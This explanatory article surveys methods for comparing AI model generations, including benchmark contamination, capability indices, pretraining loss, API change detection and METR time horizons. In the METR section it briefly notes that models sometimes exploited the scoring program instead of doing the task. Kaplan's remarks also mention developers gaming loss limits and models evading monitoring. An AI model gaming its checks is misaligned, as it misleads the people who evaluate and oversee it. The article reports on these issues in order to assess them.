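Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data. It is especially likely with SWE-bench Verified, because the problems and their solutions come from public software projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash gave exact details of a problem and its fix when given only the problem's identification number.

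GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

A false gap between generations can appear if the newer model has seen more of the solutions than the older one. A paired comparison cannot detect this problem, because it counts a remembered answer as a fix. The statistics might correctly show that the new model would score higher if the test were repeated, even though users, whose problems have no published solution, would see no improvement.

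The faults cast doubt on small differences between the best recent models, but they do not make all the earlier results worthless. OpenAI still thinks the test gave a strong signal of progress when it was new, and contamination would have to be extreme to explain most of the early rise in scores that Lovely cited. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. None of the models it tested could reproduce a complete fix from that benchmark.

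### Unequal settings

Two scores are also hard to compare if the models had different tools or different amounts of time to reason. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a major change the group made to its testing in February 2026. Epoch AI improved the software that lets models use tools and changed the limits on how much text they could read and write. Scores for the same models rose significantly. Anyone who compared an old model's score from January with a new model's score from March would have mistaken part of that rise for a gain between generations. Epoch AI retested the most important models and now shows only the newer results by default.

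Developers have not always used the same questions either. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, because some problems did not run properly on their computers. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing problems, its score would have dropped from 74.9% to 71.5%. The real effect is probably much smaller, since models in earlier tests had already solved 11 of the 16 problems that Epoch AI leaves out.

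Effort settings raise the same problem. Arena, for example, rated Claude Fable 5 at high effort and its successors at maximum effort. Choosing the same setting for both models may not make the comparison fair, since "high" can mean more computation in one generation than in the next. To compare what the models can do, a researcher should give each one enough time and suitable tools. For a user on a fixed budget, a comparison at equal cost is more useful.

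### Detecting an unannounced change

All these comparisons assume that the researcher knows which models gave the answers. Many companies offer models through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests, and can change a model without telling anyone. For example, they may save money through quantization, which means storing the model's internal numbers less precisely. Researchers can check for such changes without an answer key by testing whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same model.

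Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared Meta's original Llama models with the versions that nine companies served. They sent the same 20 to 25 prompts to both, collected about ten answers per prompt from each, and counted how many characters matched, position by position, between pairs of answers. From these counts they calculated

distance = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

where W₁ is the average similarity among the original model's answers, W₂ is the average among the company's answers, and B is the average between the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be near zero. To find out how far it can stray by chance, the researchers repeated the calculation many times with two sets of answers from the original model.

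The test found that 11 of the 31 services differed from the models Meta had released. All of Perplexity's services failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. In trials where the researchers knew which models they were comparing, the method detected the replacement of Llama 3 8B by its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, 76% of the time, and it detected swaps between unrelated models every time. All of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company and states that no provider saw the research before publication.

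Two models can give different outputs without one being worse. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two models' outputs was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy, partly because the models can fail in different ways.

Later methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Before a model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return the highest of these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages from before and after each point in time. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared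 with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 services, but none on the 19 from OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed what the changes were. Two companies said they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The method works only with APIs that reveal probabilities. Of the APIs the researchers could reach through one large marketplace, 23% revealed them.

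Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that restriction by looking for prompts for which two tokens have almost exactly the same probability of coming first in the response. The model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and even a slight change to the model can make it give the same one every time. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days, using five such prompts for most of them, and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

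Such tests can detect changes too small for a user to notice. In laboratory trials, both newer methods could often detect a single step of extra training on just one example. The tests can also flag new hardware or software, because it slightly alters the outputs. Monitoring could still help check complaints that a model has become worse, such as those about Claude during Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025, by showing whether anything changed when the complaints began. To find out whether the model got better or worse, a researcher would then have to compare its scores before and after the change on questions with known answers.

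## Placing different generations on one scale

Comparing two models on the same test works only if at least one of them gets some questions right and some wrong. Models several generations apart rarely have such a test in common. An early model would have scored zero on a test hard enough for today's best model, which would get nearly everything right on a test that suited the early one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

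Researchers have two main ways to place different generations of models on one scale. They can link many tests of different difficulty, or they can use pretraining loss, which is a meaningful measure for both weak and strong models.

### Linking tests through shared models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the linking method that Ho and colleagues describe. It starts from a formula for the score that a model m should get on a benchmark b:

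score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and it is high when the questions are about equally hard. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

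Researchers know only the scores, so a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best predict them. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose, for example, that every slope is 1 and an easy test has a difficulty of 0.

- Model A scores 50.0% on the easy test, so its capability is 0.
- Model B scores 88.1% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It also takes a hard test and scores 26.9%, which puts the hard test one unit above it, at 3.
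- Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73.1%, so its capability is 4.

C is therefore four units ahead of A. The formula also predicts the two missing results, about 5% for A on the hard test and about 98% for C on the easy one.

The comparison depends on B. If B had been unlucky and scored 18% on the hard test, C would have come out half a unit higher. Ho and colleagues reduced this risk by using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and by excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Even so, they had scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

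The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. Testers normally apply it to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a whole benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark in half would double its influence on the index.

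The scale has no natural zero or unit. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. One unit on this scale equals about 24 points on Epoch AI's published index, the ECI.

### How one gain produces different scores

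The table compares two models one unit apart, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, on three tests with a slope of 1. The last column gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, if each model answers a separate random set of questions.

| Difficulty of the test | Older model | Newer model | Questions needed for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
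| Four units below the older model | 98.2% | 99.3% | about 1,500 |
| Matched to the older model | 50.0% | 73.1% | about 65 |
| Four units above the older model | 1.8% | 4.7% | about 570 |

The same gain in capability would mean one fewer failure in about every 90 requests for a person whose requests resemble the easy test, and one fewer in about every four for someone whose work resembles the matched test. The first person could easily miss the improvement, but the second would almost certainly notice it.

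With a slope of 1, each unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7, wherever the model starts. The rise from 95% to 98% in the earlier example is nearly one unit. The same gain would raise a score of 50% to 72%.

A benchmark's slope also affects how large a gain appears. Sonnet 4.6 is 11 ECI points above Sonnet 4, or a little under half a unit. On a test where Sonnet 4 scores 50%, that gain would raise the score to 61% if the slope were 1 and to 91% if the slope were 5. A large jump on one benchmark may therefore reflect how similar its questions are in difficulty more than how much the model has improved.

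### What a single number leaves out

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues know this is not strictly true, but the assumption works fairly well. The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified and often worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Lee reports a similar split among more recent models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 when only software engineering benchmarks are counted, so a programmer could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1 despite its lower overall score.

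The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the result, and Ho and colleagues think theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also warn that people's sense of the gap between two models may reflect speed and price, which the index leaves out.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, it combines outside benchmarks with Anthropic's internal ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published many of the scores in December 2026 in the article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the values from the article's charts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both versions of the index, but Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's and 161.0 on Epoch AI's, so scores from the two versions cannot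 be compared with each other.

Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the AECI scale, 9.5 points more than Fable 5. That gap is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. On Arena's text leaderboard, however, the two Fable models are only two points apart, with the older one ahead. This mismatch could come from easy requests and errors that voters miss, or from internal benchmarks that favour the kind of work Anthropic trains its models to do.

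### The Mythos Preview jump

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations. The model's system card, where Anthropic describes its tests, included an AECI score well above the earlier trend, in which Anthropic's best models had gained about 15 points a year.

To measure the change of pace, Anthropic used a breakpoint. This method fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 1 means that the pace did not change, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled. Anthropic tried more than one place for the break:

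| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both ratios depend mainly on the same high score. They differ because Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the second calculation assigns nearly the whole jump to those two months.

A simplified case shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a company releases a model every two months and gains 15 points a year, then releases a model six points above that trend. The new model is 8.5 points ahead of its predecessor, a pace of 51 points a year, or 3.4 times the trend. It is 11 points ahead of the model released four months earlier, which is a pace of 2.2 times the trend. If the company had released the same model one month later, the first figure would have been 2.3 instead of 3.4, so the release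 date alone can greatly change the apparent acceleration.

In a more careful version of the method, the program chooses the breakpoint. Ho and colleagues tested this version on invented data with a known trend. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two or three months. But when the pace had not changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The researchers recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation, not as proof.

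Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos announcement. The company had fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the normal range of error.

If Anthropic had found a way to improve all its models faster, one might expect Opus 4.7 to score above the line too. Its score fits better with a one-time gain from something specific to Mythos Preview, such as a larger size. But nine days is very little time for one model to affect the development of another, and Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's best model when it came out. So the result weakens the case for a general acceleration but doesn't rule one out.

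A single outlying model can show that a developer has reached a higher level than its past trend predicted, but not that later models will keep improving at the new pace, because a one-time jump and a lasting acceleration look the same until the developer releases more models.

Those models have now arrived, and they suggest that progress sped up, though by much less than the higher ratio implied. In the scores that 机器之心 lists, Anthropic gained 10.5 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 16 a year. It gained 7.5 points in about three months from Fable 5 in June 2026 to Opus 5.5 in September, or about 30 a year. Each rate comes from only two models, so the ratio of about 1.9 is rough. Anthropic's unreleased models improved even faster, from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November. Mythos Preview may have been an early sign of this acceleration, but nobody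 could have established that from its score in April.

### A measure that needs no judge

The index still depends on people to write good tests, whereas pretraining loss needs only a text that the model has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −ln(p) is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.6 for 1%, so a lower loss means better prediction.

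Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The text itself supplies the correct answers, so no expert has to grade anything. Even a poor model gets a useful score, and a good one can keep improving until the only uncertainty left is inherent in the text.

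In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using this measure across the industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in prediction is central to understanding progress in AI, and it reports OpenAI's results going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki hopes developers will agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not exceed each one until they can better understand and monitor their models.

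overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages by token, these figures mean that the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. (This is a geometric average.) A change of that size in predicting tokens does not sound like the difference between an early chatbot and a research mathematician, and nothing in the number itself would tell a user what the new model could do.

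In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which makes it less likely than a public benchmark to have leaked into training data.

Loss can miss most of the progress between model generations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between them, scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

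Loss can also change for reasons that have little to do with quality. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict, so two equally good models can have different average losses per token. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have made this correction. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although he notes that OpenAI acknowledges it used little test text.

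### When loss and capability disagree

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own curve. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. These are some of the figures from his charts that 机器之心 gives:

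| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so OpenAI's figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's. Anthropic's three Sonnet models have almost the same loss, yet the last is 10.5 points more capable than the first. A researcher who looked only at loss would have reported no progress between them.

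GPT-4.5 presents the opposite problem. Its loss is clearly lower than o3's, so it predicts text better, but it scores 12 points lower on the capability index. A strict limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

This comparison also helps explain the odd reception of GPT-4.5. It predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, but some people hoped for progress like o3's on hard problems, which mostly comes from a later stage of training. We can't tell from its lower loss whether GPT-4.5 wrote better poems, because readers don't necessarily prefer the writing of a model that predicts text better.

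Loss and capability can both improve without improving proportionally. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and AECI rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but AECI rose by 4.8 points. Similarly, 机器之心 reports that METR found no acceleration in the capability scores of OpenAI's models comparable to the acceleration in loss.

Kaplan also worried that a developer who wanted to stay under a limit could manipulate the loss, making it look worse without making the finished product worse, for example by changing the last part of pretraining. Customers do not buy a model for its loss, so this would barely hurt the developer. Making a model do badly on capability tests is riskier, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or conceal what the model can do.

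Pachocki's measure, loss, has advantages over the index. Developers can calculate it before the later stages of training, and a fall in it may be an early sign of abilities that no benchmark yet tests. But Kaplan's examples show that loss cannot replace a test of the finished model. He proposes tracking both, along with how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

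### Do equal numbers mean equal gains?

Saying that Fable 5.2's 9.5-point gain is half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3 assumes that a point represents the same increase in capability at both ends of the scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no current measure of AI capability justifies this assumption.

Lewis's argument relies on the distinction in measurement theory between ordinal and interval scales. An ordinal scale only ranks things, like the finishing places in a race. The winner may have beaten the second runner by a minute, and the second may have beaten the third by a fraction of a second. An interval scale also has equal units, so going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 °C to 30 °C. Lewis thinks capability measures are usually good enough to rank models but do not show how large the gaps between them are.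 If he is right, these measures cannot show whether progress is speeding up or whether one release was a bigger leap than another.

The ECI's units come from the logistic function σ, so a rise from 50% to 73.1% and a rise from 98.2% to 99.3% each count as one unit. Lewis notes that other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well. The normal curve in Thurstone's formula has nearly the same shape, but it makes the second rise only about 61% as large as the first. The newer model is better under either curve, but the relative size of the two gains differs, and no fact about the models determines which comparison is right.

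Lewis concedes that the choice of curve has little effect on the broad picture. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. But he does not take this as evidence that the units are sound, because any scale on which the models are spread fairly evenly would match their ranking closely. And a ranking is a bad way to measure the speed of progress, because a company would climb a hundred places if it released a hundred small upgrades, but only one if it made the same progress in a single release.

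The changing supply of benchmarks is a more serious problem. People design new tests to separate the models that exist at the time. If each new test covers a narrower range of difficulty, small advances produce large increases in score, which can make slowing progress look steady. The index is meant to correct for this by estimating a slope for each test, but the correction assumes that every test's curve has the same basic shape. That assumption is doubtful, because a model that guesses on a test with four options per question scores about 25%, not 0%, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

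Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the top ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of task length accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI treats the two results as consistent, but Lewis replies that both could come from the same flaw in measurement, since the same people and pressures shape the tests. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which is an independent reason to think that something real changed, though it doesn't confirm the 90% figure.

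### What survives the objection

The same-shape assumption can be tested by comparing three models on several benchmarks. If the formula is right, the gap between the first and second models, divided by the gap between the second and third, should be the same on every benchmark, whatever its difficulty or slope. If this held across many models and tests, the units would be more than a convention. Scores near 0% and 100% would be of little use, because a few lucky answers can change the estimated gap a lot.

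Passing the check would still not fully answer Lewis. It would show that the index has consistent units for the ability to score well on benchmarks, which is not quite the ability people care about. Lewis uses the example of football, where running speed has good units and fast players tend to be better, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. He argues that loss has a similar weakness, and the Fable figures support him. A researcher can measure loss very precisely without knowing how much capability a given fall in it will bring.

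Arena ratings have a meaningful unit, because a given rating gap predicts the same win rate whether the models are old or new. Lewis accepts that such ratings can measure the chance of winning. But they measure voters' preferences, which can stay almost the same while performance on difficult work improves.

A ranking alone is enough to compare the size of some steps between models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 score 127, 137 and 149 on AECI. If that order is right, the step from GPT-4o to o3 must be larger than the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, because it also includes the step from GPT-4.5 to o3. This holds on any scale that keeps the order. The steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 do not overlap, so a ranking alone cannot show which was larger. People who argue about whether GPT-5 was a disappointing step may therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about the size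 of the step.

For a practical decision, a unit that fits the work is often better. An insurer can count how many claims the old and new models get wrong, and what each mistake costs. That shows what the improvement is worth to the insurer, even if nobody can say how much more capable the new model is in general. For a broader comparison, researchers can count the hours a human would need for the same work, although Lewis doubts that each hour represents the same amount of capability.

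## Measuring gains by the length of task a model can finish

METR measures capability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) proposed METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The meaning of that figure depends on how METR calculates it, even though it sounds far more concrete than a score of 161 on an index.

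### From stopwatch to curve

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. To measure how long a task is, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. Typically about four people try each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours.

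Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid measurement of how long people take to complete 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate.

Next, the model attempts every task six times, with tools and a limit on how long it can work. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers check for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary. METR then fits a logistic curve:

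ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The right-hand side is zero at the 50% horizon, so t₅₀ = 2^(α/β). An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which gives t₈₀ = t₅₀ / 2^(ln 4/β).

If β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is four hours, the 80% horizon is 48 minutes. The table shows how success rates change if this model's successors double the horizon once, and then twice more.

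| Length of task for a human | 4-hour horizon | 8-hour horizon | 32-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 65% | 86% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 35% | 65% |

Doubling a model's horizon from four hours to eight raises its success rate on four-hour tasks only from 50% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a standard significance test, a user would have to give each model about 180 such tasks. At one task per workday, that would take more than eight months for each model. With 15-minute tasks, the user would need about 750 per model. After three doublings, about 23 four-hour tasks per model would be enough.

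### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, so a model's chances can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

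Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model tried a task several times, all its attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. So a user whose tasks a model always fails will get little from trying again, and may see no progress until a later model can do that kind of work.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the code might finish much sooner.

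Finally, the tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a definite test of success, and they don't depend on earlier conversations or other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when all of their work was judged, not just what a program could check.

### The same models, different horizons

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, partly because some had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again:

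| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error, but the gaps between generations changed a lot. Epoch AI had put GPT-5's horizon at 25 times GPT-4's, a smaller step than the 36-fold one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On the new figures, GPT-5's horizon is 61 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4. METR didn't run GPT-3 again, but if its old estimate still holds, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shrinks to about 23-fold, which would make it the smaller of the two.

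The doubling time on METR's chart also depends on the starting date, so people can correctly quote about seven, four or three months. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every seven months in both versions. Since 2023, it has doubled every 165 days in the old version and every 131 days in the new one. Since 2024, it has doubled every 89 days in the new version.

The revision raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than before, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

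Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than they affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon doubles and the ratios between models stay the same.

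That protection fails if the error differs between short and long tasks. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The ratio between two models' horizons is still usually more reliable than either horizon alone, particularly when both horizons come from similar tasks. The horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5 do not come from similar tasks, since GPT-4's is minutes long and GPT-5's is hours long.

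### Running out of tasks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon of any model would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months earlier. By March, Cotra (2026) thought the forecast was much too conservative, and said so in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

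Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Opus 4.6 succeeded at so many tasks that its 50% point depended on a few very long ones, most of which had estimated human completion times. Different results on a handful of tasks could have moved that point by many hours. The upper limit is especially uncertain because a model that rarely fails gives little evidence of the task length at which it would start failing.

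The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, which overlaps with the one for Opus 4.6. Taking the two intervals separately, the newer model's horizon could be less than half as long as the older one's or more than 20 times as long. Neither extreme is likely, but the published horizons give little information about how much the two models differ.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR could barely distinguish Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6, because any horizon between 5.3 and 16 hours would have been inside the interval for Opus 4.6, and any longer measurement would have been unreliable. Anthropic's capability index, however, put Mythos Preview well above the company's earlier trend. Timothy B. Lee (2026) had warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI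 performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

### Separating models whose intervals overlap

Much of the uncertainty in a model's time horizon comes from the choice of tasks, which tends to affect both models in a comparison alike. Comparing the models task by task, as Miller recommends, removes much of this uncertainty from the estimated difference between them.

Comparing scores task by task can reveal differences that are hard to see from overlapping intervals. In January, METR moved its tests to new software and ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the old system (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes on the new one (interval 39 to 150). Although these intervals overlap almost completely, the task-by-task comparison showed that o3 did significantly better on the old system, as did GPT-4o.

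The same approach could distinguish two models even if the intervals for their horizons overlapped by dozens of hours. Suppose a new model solves eight long tasks that its predecessor failed, and fails one that its predecessor solved. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

A result like that shows which model is better, but not by how many hours. METR can get one only from tasks hard enough that the models perform differently on them.

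### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve, the same one for every model. Their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, though some differences were small enough to be chance.

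Difficulty for models rose fairly steadily with human time at most task lengths, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model would therefore need much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. A user who felt little difference between a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon may have been right, because the second was only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any length.

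This is a measurable example of Lewis's general doubt about units. It affects models from the GPT-4 era more than recent ones, but nobody knows whether the roughly straight-line relationship continues beyond about 30 hours, where the suite ends. Other kinds of work may not have such a relationship. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which the time a task takes people was a poor guide to AI success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

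They also calculated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' ability at software tasks even where its minutes and hours are misleading.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 a dispute began over how well task-length measurements describe real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

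Three days later, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared OpenAI's data with forecasts and benchmarks. It also used figures from Google's safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). METR had no reliable measurements for such recent models, so Naam used time horizons estimated from ECI scores. The table gives his ratios, all at 80% success.

| Source of the longer horizon | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
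|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| ECI scores of the leading models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario from 2025 | 111 | 114 |

The leading models have an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing it by Naam's ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the converted scores implied.

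OpenAI agrees that there is a gap. The company reported that its models do worse on tasks employees assign than on those in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. People dispute what the gap means, and Naam's post discusses three objections: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

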